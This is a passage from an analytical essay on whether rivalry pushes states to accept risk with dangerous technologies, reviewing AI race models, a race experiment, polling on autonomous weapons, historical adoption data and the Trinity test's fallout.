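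But η measures everything a state loses when its rival wins, not only hostility, so it can be high because the two are enemies or because the technology is extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* gives the example of a new fighter jet or tank. Few states would seriously compromise safety to develop one first, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do them little harm. Similarly, friendlier relations might not lower η much if the technology were valuable enough. Lowering η does not always increase safety either, since in the limiting case above, two states that are exactly level choose no safety at all for any η greater than zero.

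Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion about close races, because states in their model can wait until they have learned to use the technology more safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard uses a risky version even while it is behind. The shared risk then falls if it catches up.

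A state that is far behind has little reason to take a risk, because it will probably lose anyway. A state that has drawn level has a fair chance without taking one. A state that is only somewhat behind may have a real chance only if it takes the risk, and its rival may win while it waits to learn more.

This disagreement matters to a government deciding whether to share technology with a rival that is slightly behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that, with public information, closing the gap makes a decisive race more dangerous, while Stafford and colleagues find that it can make a hostile race safer. The first result seems more relevant when each side has a single chance to deploy and the second when both can still learn, but in a real race it may be hard to tell which situation applies.

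### When safety research backfires

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the risk, or can increase it, because people behave less cautiously when an activity becomes safer (risk compensation).

In the worked example, research that makes going fast safer can raise the chance of disaster. When e is 0 and D is 5, the threshold is 3, so both states are careful and haste causes no disasters. If researchers halve the danger of going fast, from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold doubles to 6, both states go fast, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent. When e is 1, however, both states were already going fast, so the same research cuts the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent.

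So compensation can do this much damage only where states were holding back because of the danger. Stafford and colleagues similarly say that their finding applies when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the effect may already exist in AI. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. One commenter replied that AI developers are not meaningfully holding back in the first place, in which case safety work is simply good. If so, the developers' lack of restraint is itself alarming.

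Faster safety research may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger grows in proportion to this gap, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

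*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that, in a race with this structure, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. This agrees with the worked example but conflicts with the bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption*. Hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to maintain, presumably because neither side can check that the other has slowed down.

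### Why states at peace still arm

All of these models start with a race in progress, so they don't explain why rivals who expect to remain at peace would compete. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on states misreading each other's intentions. In its model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use their weapons to deter attack and seize territory, but the weapons also affect how they settle other disputes, so a stronger state gets better terms without fighting.

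Two rival states would both save money by limiting their forces, but they can do so only within what Fearon calls the war constraint, which is that each state must prefer peace to attacking. Arming to deter a rival is expensive, which makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for it. The rival then has to arm more to deter that state, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. As a result, both states can end up heavily armed while remaining at peace.

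In an earlier draft, *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), weapons accumulate. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, where m is a force ratio and not the decisiveness parameter above. Each state builds until the other could no longer win by adding one more unit unanswered. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, each state stops at one unit. At 1.5 to one, each stops at three, and at 1.1 to one, at eleven. As the ratio approaches one to one, the stopping point rises without limit, though neither state attacks.

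This is a serious difficulty for premise 7. In Fearon's models the absence of war is partly a result of arming, so it cannot by itself show that the pressure to arm has gone. But the models also give the reply some support, because in them states need fewer weapons to keep the peace when they care less about taking territory and when war would do them more harm. Both have plausibly become true of great powers since 1945. However, the models don't show that states that arm less are also more cautious about new technology, because the weapons in them, like those in Hoffman's, never go wrong.

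### What the models take for granted

The race models assume premise 3 by assuming a trade-off between safety and performance, so they cannot be evidence for that premise. The assumption does not always hold. Poudre B, for example, was both safer to fire than raw guncotton and more useful as a propellant. Where a safer design also performs better, a race could speed up its adoption and reduce the danger.

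The states in these models are also much better informed than real governments. They usually know the odds of a disaster and how much speed improves their chances of winning. Real officials dispute both, and an agency that wants the new weapon may supply the estimates, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap debate. A state that overrates the value of speed could race in a situation where a correctly informed state in the model would wait.

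Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for any real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify and use officials' expressions of certainty as a substitute. Without independent measurements, an analyst can explain nearly any decision afterward by choosing suitable values for these two parameters.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager fix each state's budget and put both states in the race from the start, though they note that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons program. Such a model can show how states behave once they are racing, but it leaves out states that considered entering and decided against it, a choice that weaker rivalry should make more common.

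Experiments can test whether people under pressure choose as the equations predict. In the laboratory game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, unsafe development brings a higher payoff in every round, but the accumulated risk of a setback falls only on whoever finishes ahead. The game can therefore test whether players who are behind gamble on unsafe development, but not how players act when a disaster would harm everyone.

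## Experiments on racing and risk-taking

Few controlled experiments have studied how people behave in a race for a dangerous technology. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), and their results only partly support the claim in the title.

### A race for two pounds

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 players. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African. Each player represented a company racing one other player's company for "technological supremacy."

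In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

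A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on, and what a player could expect to earn if both players always made the same choice.

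| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the two riskier groups, pairs who always chose Safe would have done far better than pairs who always chose Unsafe, yet most choices were Unsafe. Some of these choices were sensible. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once will win by half a step with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. But if the rival responds with an Unsafe step of its own, the lead disappears and both players risk a setback.

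Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the players were not. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, whose players chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in either of the other groups. So people responded to danger, but not to the difference between a large danger and a very large one. The researchers also measured each player's appetite for risk beforehand, using a choice among coin-flip gambles, and found that it did not predict how that player raced.

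### What leaders and laggards did

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, the chance of choosing Unsafe rose to about 65 percent when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. However, in a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

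The evidence that falling behind increases risk-taking is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, being one step behind raised the chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind did not take more risks than players who were ahead.

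Fernández Domingos and Han could fairly reply that the effect doesn't show in the average because people who like choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so. They also cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the rewards. It is therefore plausible that a laggard will gamble, but this game provides only modest support for that prediction. The copying fits the models better, particularly those with one equilibrium in which both sides are careful and another in which both hurry.

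Every player in the game had a rival and every race had the same prize, which limits what we can infer from it about states. Without a group that played alone or for a smaller prize, we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in each round. Premise 4 depends on this comparison, as does premise 7, which says that weaker rivalry produces more caution.

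A setback in the game hurt only the winner. A player who was behind could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and lose nothing if that wasn't enough to catch up. A state that is behind in developing a dangerous pathogen has no such protection, because a leak from its laboratory could kill its own people whether or not it was going to win. The game also leaves out harm to the rival. Players might have been more careful if their own setback could have wiped out someone else's earnings, or they might have cared only about their own earnings.

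### Does a rival's weapon change people's minds?

Survey researchers can tell some people about a rival and not others, which the race game did not do. Michael Horowitz tried this in 2016 with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had already found that most Americans opposed them. Horowitz put a similar question to a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. With no further information, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent favored them, according to *How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter 2016). Support rose among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

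Horowitz also looked at the effect of rivals. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that when adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, people's moral qualms "go away." He is more careful in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), where he says only that opposition depends on context and that many people have no settled view on the subject.

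Carpenter objected that every scenario gave people a reason to like the weapons, and none described a robot that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz answered that most people started out opposed, so the interesting question was whether favorable information could change their minds. That is a reasonable defense of the study, but Carpenter's objection matters for the argument about rivalry because a government deciding whether to rush would hear about the rival and the malfunctions together.

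Later polls found that support for military AI rises if rivals develop it. In 2018, Brookings found that 30 percent of adult internet users in the United States wanted AI developed for warfare, and 45 percent did if adversaries were already doing it. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 39 percent supported American development of autonomous AI weapons, and 53 percent did if other countries developed them first, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives the sample as 3,128 adults and reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent under the same condition.

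The two increases, 15 and 14 points, are nearly equal. But they come from polls, not experiments. If the same people answer both questions, the second more or less prompts them to change their answer.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who read that a rival was already developing them, and also among those who read that an ally was. Fear of attack can't easily explain the effect of an ally's program. People may have concluded that the weapons must be useful or respectable if friendly countries wanted them, which is closer to emulation.

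News of foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit military AI. An earlier experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* suggests why. Americans rated one statement in favor of investing more in military AI to keep up with China and another in favor of cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. Their ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people evidently saw no conflict between the two policies.

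GovAI also tested different ways of talking about a race. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China made little difference. An article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 percent, though a similar warning from Stephen Hawking had no clear effect. Everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had first read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the idea of a race by itself. It does show that talk of a race can make people more cautious if it emphasizes the danger.

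### Wanting a weapon and accepting its dangers

People who want their country to have a weapon because China has one may still want it to work properly first. Most Americans seem to want safety as well as strength. In the 2025 Gallup survey that also asked about autonomous weapons, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found in July 2025 that majorities of both parties wanted a treaty banning AI weapons that can fire on their own. In a February 2026 poll, 49 percent favored researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 percent favored deployment (ITIF, *2026 AI public opinion memo*).

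The preference also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, in seven countries including China and the United States. People generally put safety ahead of innovation. However, the study was about AI in general, and people who favor caution in the abstract might think differently if they believed a rival was about to win.

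*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, came closer to testing this. Their preregistered experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy. Information about the risk changed people's views in much the same way in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A 2023 American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, likewise found that attitudes depended most on how error-prone people believed the weapons were.

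This is weak evidence against premise 3, at least as a claim about voters, because facing a hostile state did not make people noticeably more supportive of the weapon. But an enemy on the battlefield differs from a rival that may get the weapon first. A better test would vary both the rival's progress and the weapon's accident rate, and measure whether people tolerate more accidents when the rival is close to getting the weapon. None of these studies did that, so they show that a rival increases demand for a weapon, but not that it increases tolerance for an unsafe one.

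### Volunteers and governments

Paid volunteers are probably a fair guide to some basic habits of governments, such as matching a competitor's behavior, because officials are people too, but they are a poor guide to how much risk a state will accept. The most a player could win by finishing first was £2, and nobody died in a setback. Such small stakes could make players more reckless than a minister would be, because they have little to lose, or less reckless, because a player who loses the race doesn't have to fear invasion. I don't expect these two effects to cancel out, and we can't tell from the experiment which is larger.

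A state also has intelligence agencies, safety engineers and rival departments, and it may spend years on a decision that each player had two minutes to make. These groups can catch mistakes, but they can also exaggerate the threat.

Voters matter in a different way, because they can make a policy easier or harder for leaders to pursue. But Horowitz notes that the public knows little about most foreign policy questions and takes many of its cues from elites. If so, a 14-point rise in support after a mention of foreign rivals may be better evidence of how easily a government could win public support for a weapons program than of why it wanted one.

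Evidence from people closer to the decisions is thin and somewhat contradictory. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found more opposition to these weapons among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and the most among active-duty troops. Safety may have been one reason, since troops would have to fight alongside the weapons, but they may also dislike a weapon that could replace them.

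Politicians may worry less than the public that automation will cause accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically. Members of the public thought an accidental launch more likely if a computer was in charge, but the MPs did not. There are only 650 MPs, so any sample of them is small and could easily miss a real difference. The MPs were also judging a Russian system, not one that their own government wanted to build.

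The study also suggests a reason other than haste for accepting danger. A leader might back down from a nuclear threat at the last moment, but a computer would not unless someone had programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected people to take the automated threat more seriously, and they found some support for this in all three samples, though the results were inconsistent. If they are right, a government might choose an automated system because it is dangerous, and extra time to make the system safer would not remove that incentive.

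## Statistics on technology adoption since 1820

Premise 2 is about how quickly governments put useful technology to work, which laboratory games and surveys about reactions to a rival don't measure. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, tested a version of it on nearly two centuries of records in a July 2021 article in *World Politics*. They asked why many technologies spread quickly through many countries in some periods and slowly in others, whereas most earlier researchers had asked why some countries adopt technology faster than others. Milner and Solstad argue that adoption speeds up when states are more equal in power, because governments then have more to fear from being backward.

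### Why equality might speed adoption

In their formal model, a government decides how much to support a new technology that consumers want and established firms oppose. The state may later get into a dispute with another state. If the two are closely matched, both escalate, and better technology raises a state's chance of winning. If they are far apart, the weaker one backs down.

When power is very unequal, slightly better technology will rarely change the result, because most possible opponents are much stronger or much weaker. The same improvement is more likely to matter when power is more equal, since more opponents are close in strength. The government then has more reason to overrule the firms, and the firms have less reason to resist because they would suffer from a defeat too. The model works the same way whether the two sides fight or negotiate, so these effects don't require a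 war.

Milner and Solstad measure inequality of power with system concentration, the degree to which a few states hold the world's material power. Each state's share of that power is the average of its shares of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. System concentration is the square root of (S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where S is the sum of the squared shares and n is the number of states. It is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything.

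For example, in a world of ten states where one has 28 percent of the power and the others have 8 percent each, the score is 0.2. If two states have half each and the other eight have nothing, it is about 0.67. The actual score has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

The adoption data cover twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* lists railroads, ships, trucks, tractors, electricity, telephones, computers and cash machines, among others. Each observation is the growth in a country's per-person use of one technology in one year. Milner and Solstad stop tracking a technology once its use starts to fall in the country that uses it most. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams after it got telephones would look technologically backward.

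### The main result

The main regression uses 82,567 of these country-technology-years. The coefficient on concentration is −0.336, so a one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with growth about 1.3 percentage points a year faster (0.04 × 0.336 ≈ 0.013). An increase of that size raises average annual growth in use from 4.26 percent to 5.6 percent and cuts the doubling time of use per person from a little over 16 years to a little over 12.

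War seems to matter much less. If a country was at war with another state in the previous year, its adoption was only about 0.4 percentage points faster, and this difference is not statistically significant. In two other versions of the regression, the difference is about as small and only weakly significant.

This suggests that states feel pressure to modernize even when they aren't fighting, which counts against premise 7. If the pressure came mainly from combat, countries at war should have adopted technology faster. However, a small coefficient on war doesn't prove that war gives governments little incentive to modernize, because war also destroys factories and uses up money. For this reason, Milner and Solstad made no prediction about war's overall effect.

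Wars elsewhere may also push governments at peace to adopt technology. When Milner and Solstad replaced concentration with the number of wars in the world, they found that countries adopted technology faster in years with more wars, even after allowing for whether the country had recently fought. They found the same for world military spending and for militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If governments at peace do react to wars elsewhere, a decline in major war would reduce the pressure even on states that were never likely to fight one, as premise 7 predicts.

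The data are evidence that rivalry can speed adoption in a country that is not at war, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if no country were at war.

### Does concentration measure rivalry?

Concentration measures who has power, so it can miss how threatened states feel. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals during the Cold War, but Milner and Solstad treat the period as one of weak competition because the two states held so much of the world's power. Adoption was also about 1.8 percentage points a year slower during the Cold War than Milner and Solstad's other variables would predict. That difference is larger than the one in their headline result, and it counts against the view that rivalry without war speeds adoption.

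They could reply that two dominant powers made the world more predictable for other states and left those states little hope of catching up. But that would mean concentration does not measure rivalry as defined here, since the Cold War was about as strong a rivalry as there has been by that definition. Communist governments also gave consumer goods such as cars a low priority, which may explain part of the slowdown.

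Milner and Solstad find that concentration explains about 31 percent of the yearly variation in the number of militarized disputes and about 12 percent of the variation in the number of wars, but only about 1 percent of the variation in the share of states that enter disputes. The share seems a better measure of how threatened a typical state was, because the number of disputes can rise simply because there are more states.

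The evidence is also thinnest for great powers, which account for only about 9 percent of the observations. Their coefficient is smaller (−0.267, compared with −0.345 for other states) and much less certain. The study's results are therefore mostly about countries such as Sweden, which could not have fought a great power on equal terms.

Concentration of power could also slow adoption by limiting supply, even if governments don't fear their rivals. A few dominant states can more easily agree to keep technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. When power is more equal, there are more sellers, and each has a reason to arm its rivals' enemies. Milner and Solstad think this matters mainly for the most advanced and military technologies, because governments rarely restricted the others for long.

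### One world history

Technology might also change the distribution of power, since a country that builds railroads and steel mills becomes stronger. To see which change comes first, Milner and Solstad use Granger tests to check whether the past values of one variable help predict another, after accounting for the second variable's own past. They find that changes in the concentration of power help predict later adoption, whether they look back one year or as many as four, but that adoption does not help predict later concentration.

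This makes it less likely that the main result has cause and effect reversed. A third cause, such as a long recovery from war or an expansion of trade, might still change the balance of power first and adoption a few years later, and Milner and Solstad say clearly that the test cannot establish causation.

Concentration has only one value each year, the same for every country, so the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 200 different values of it. Milner and Solstad calculate their margins of error as though each pairing of a country with a technology were independent of the others. But other world events in a given year can affect all the pairings at once, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger than the published figure.

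Another version of the analysis uses yearly world averages, which avoids counting the same year many times. In this version, concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption, with a coefficient of −0.352. Adding the world's average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient to −0.225. Allowing for the similarity between each year's pace and the previous year's reduces the immediate coefficient to only −0.066, although a permanent change in concentration would still build up to roughly the original effect over time. The relationship survives, but neighboring years are so alike that the 188 years amount to far fewer independent tests.

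The measure that deals most directly with competition among great powers is one of the alternatives, and it does worse. It counts the possible coalitions of great powers that would control at least half of the great powers' resources but would fall below half if any member left. A higher count should mean more competition. In the yearly averages, this measure has no clear relationship with adoption once the analysis includes democracy.

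The mix of technologies could also mislead us. Cellphones spread far faster than railroads did, and if fast-spreading technologies happened to arrive when concentration was low, we would wrongly attribute their speed to low concentration. Leaving out communication technologies does shrink the coefficient from −0.336 to −0.209. But the result also holds for 1900 to 2000 alone, so the internet boom after 2000 can't be the whole explanation.

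### Sweden builds a railroad

Milner and Solstad use Sweden to show how a change abroad could alter a government's policy. By 1853, the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railroads for more than 25 years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice obtained royal permission to build them with private money, but failed both times. Opponents pointed to earlier public works that had lost money, such as the Göta Canal, and some warned that trains would spread cholera. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position.

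The Crimean War began in October 1853, shortly before Sweden's parliament met. Parliament soon approved large public investments in railroads. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw their financing as finance minister, compared the railroads to fortifications. The government put Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's mechanical corps, in charge of planning and building the main lines. By the early 1870s, railroads were taking almost 15 percent of government revenue.

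Sweden's leaders already knew that trains could carry troops. Reports on the subject had circulated in neighboring Denmark for two decades, and nobody in the Swedish debate disputed the point. The change was that defense now seemed more urgent. This is good evidence that a foreign threat helps leaders overcome domestic opposition, though it is one case and Milner and Solstad chose it as an illustration.

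The Swedish case is weaker evidence for the effect of concentration. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by the paper's own estimate should raise adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The Crimean War was a much bigger change, and it was a major war, with Britain and France on one side and Russia on the other. Sweden was not fighting in it, so the case does show that a state at peace can come under military pressure. But it also suggests that without a major war somewhere, the Swedish parliament might have kept refusing.

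### From trucks to weapons

Most of the twenty technologies are civilian. This makes the study a hard test in one way, because military competition would not obviously affect the adoption of tractors or telephones. But if concentration works through fear of attack, its effect should be stronger for technologies that are useful in war. Milner and Solstad report that the coefficient grows by about 20 percent when they drop televisions and cash machines, the two they consider least useful.

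I don't find this persuasive. In Milner and Solstad's other checks, the coefficient grows even more, to −0.465, when they drop transport technologies other than railroads. These include trucks, ships and aircraft, which are useful in war, so dropping them should have weakened the relationship if military value explained it.

*Arms Technology Data* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) allows a more direct comparison by recording when each state adopted 29 weapons technologies between 1816 and 2023. (The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31.) Relative to its own usual speed, a country adopted a weapon about 2.5 years sooner if it was at war at some point in the first ten years after the weapon appeared, and about 3.2 years sooner if a neighbor adopted it in those ten years. Wealth, democracy and material power made no clear difference in this comparison.

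War therefore seems to matter more for weapons than for technology in general. The result for neighbors is more useful here because it doesn't require a war. It fits fear of a better-armed neighbor, but it could also reflect emulation or an arms dealer selling to both countries. The result for war is ambiguous too, because some of these wars may have started after the country adopted the weapon. Hariri and Wingender find that states that started wars won 89 percent of them when their arms were more advanced than their opponents', compared with 50 percent when their arms were less advanced. Better weapons may have encouraged some governments to fight.

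Armed forces can adopt new technology faster than businesses. The British Navy Board first ordered copper sheathing for the hulls of large warships in 1779, and by 1786 the whole Royal Navy had it. Only 3 percent of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it that year, and only 18 percent had it 30 years later. *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe*, an earlier study by Hariri and Wingender, also finds that arms spread faster than civilian technology.

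Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, appears to contradict this, since he finds no difference between the two. But he uses patent citations, which measure how often later inventors build on an idea. A navy can sheathe all its ships in copper without inspiring any patents, so his result is weak evidence of how quickly states adopt weapons.

None of these datasets can test premise 3, because they count railroads and rifles but not accidents such as derailments and burst barrels. Hariri and Wingender also exclude experimental prototypes, which often carry the greatest risk, from their definition of adoption. Milner and Solstad come closest to the subject with the warning about cholera in Sweden. Parliament overrode that safety objection, but the example doesn't show whether anyone who voted for the railroads took the danger seriously.

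### Creative insecurity

Milner and Solstad build on the work of Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech. According to the university's summary of his book *The Politics of Innovation*, Taylor argues that countries should innovate more when external threats outweigh domestic tensions, a condition he calls "creative insecurity." Part of his reasoning is that a threatened country must either find a way to pay for strategic imports or make the goods at home.

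In Taylor's theory, innovation depends on how external threats compare with domestic conflict, so a dangerous neighbor alone is not enough to make a country innovate. A country that faces invasion but is divided by class or ethnic conflict may innovate less than a united country under a milder threat. This could explain why two countries respond differently to the same war, which a theory based on worldwide concentration cannot do.

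Taylor (2018) ranks foreign threats on a scale from no military action, through threats, displays and uses of force, to war. It reports that countries facing higher levels of threat tended to have higher national innovation rates between 1975 and 1995. The correlations are modest, with none above 0.35, so even the strongest would account for at most about an eighth of the variation among countries. They also don't show whether threatened countries innovate because of the threat. Israel and Taiwan, for example, differ from most countries in many ways besides having dangerous neighbors.

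Taylor (2017) also tries to rule out the main competing explanation, that good domestic institutions produce innovation. He lists durable democracies that innovate poorly, such as India and Botswana, and rich ones that are only average, such as Australia and Norway. These cases show that democracy is not sufficient for innovation, but it could still make innovation more likely. In Milner and Solstad's main regression, a move from the most autocratic score to the most democratic is associated with very roughly 2 percentage points more adoption a year, which is at least comparable to their result for concentration.

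### Ten thousand years of weapons

Evidence from a much longer period points away from rivalry as an explanation. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues trace military technologies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They find that the best predictors of progress were world population, connections between regions, and earlier inventions such as ironworking and horse riding. The size of a state's population or territory mattered little. The result is notable because Turchin, who led the group, worries elsewhere that states would decay without competition.

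Population presumably matters because more people have more ideas, and connections matter because they let those ideas spread. Even a threatened state cannot adopt a technology before the inventions it depends on exist. For example, a ruler who needed cavalry against his enemies could not have it until people had learned to ride.

Time scale probably explains much of the difference between these findings and those of Milner and Solstad. If most societies faced dangerous neighbors for most of the last ten thousand years, rivalry could have pushed all of them hard without explaining why some got better weapons sooner. That would depend on what each society knew about and could make. By the 19th century, news of a new technology traveled quickly and a government could often buy it abroad, so adoption depended more on the government's willingness to act. Sweden, for instance, could build railroads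 using technology invented elsewhere once its government stopped refusing to pay for them.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Milner and Solstad found that concentration predicts how fast the twenty technologies spread, but they found no link between concentration and when the technologies were invented. Taylor finds a link between threats and innovation, but he compares countries within a 20-year period, and a country can invent more than its neighbors without changing when a technology first appears in the world.

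Turchin and colleagues' measure of connections between regions may include some of the competition that Milner and Solstad try to isolate. Armies travelled the same routes as ideas, and a society could learn about a new weapon by facing it in battle. The study therefore does not show that rivalry was unimportant.

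## Historical cases of risks taken, refused and abandoned

Memos, orders and memoirs can show what officials knew about a danger, unlike adoption statistics. For each case, this section covers what danger officials knew about, what they thought their rival was doing, what they decided, and whether the records show that the rival was the reason. The last is the hardest to establish, because officials who want a new weapon will usually mention the enemy even when they want it for other reasons.

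### The Trinity test

On July 16, 1945, the US Army set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. The test can look like an example of a reckless race, because some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. CNM's *Testing the Bomb*, a college history text, traces the worry to calculations that Edward Teller made in the summer of 1942. If a bomb got hot enough, nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too.

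Arthur Compton, who ran the project's physics laboratory in Chicago, remembered being horrified by the possibility that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he wrote in a 1956 memoir that CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes, than to take a chance of ending humanity. If he really thought so in 1942, at least one senior scientist would have refused the risk even if it meant losing to the Nazis. But he published those words 14 years later, when everyone knew that the air had not caught fire. He also never had to choose, because Hans Bethe soon worked out that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it.

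OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that scientists at Los Alamos discussed whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and dismissed it as unlikely. Teller and two colleagues did not finish their full written analysis, which recommended more work, until August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists seem to have gone ahead because they believed the calculations, which they'd had three years to check, though a critic could fairly say that "unlikely" isn't good enough when everyone's life is at stake. This part of the story is weak evidence that rivalry makes people reckless.

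The fallout is better evidence. Weeks before the test, J. O. Hirschfelder and John Magee warned in a memo of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that safety was not a top priority. Still, according to OSTI, Army intelligence agents mapped everyone living within 40 miles, and the planners set up monitoring stations and drew up evacuation plans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly afraid of legal liability.

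The planners were also under time pressure because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed the result as soon as possible. On June 30 they set July 16 as the earliest date, although forecasters expected better weather on July 18 and 19, and wind and rain would affect where the dust fell.

Heavy fallout landed beyond the site. The Army's survey had missed several ranch families, who received significant doses over the next two weeks. Livestock bled and lost their hair. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that no house his team investigated had received a dangerous amount. But he considered the dust potentially very dangerous across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and he wanted any future test held at a site with nobody living within 150 miles.

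The war with Japan and the coming negotiations with Stalin can explain why the test took place in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb explains why the project began, but not this timing, because Germany had surrendered in May. In late 1944, American investigators had already found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Hitler's scientists were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The record does show rivalry reducing a safety margin, but only by a few days, and Germany was no longer the main rival.

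### Authority to fire, and bombers in the air

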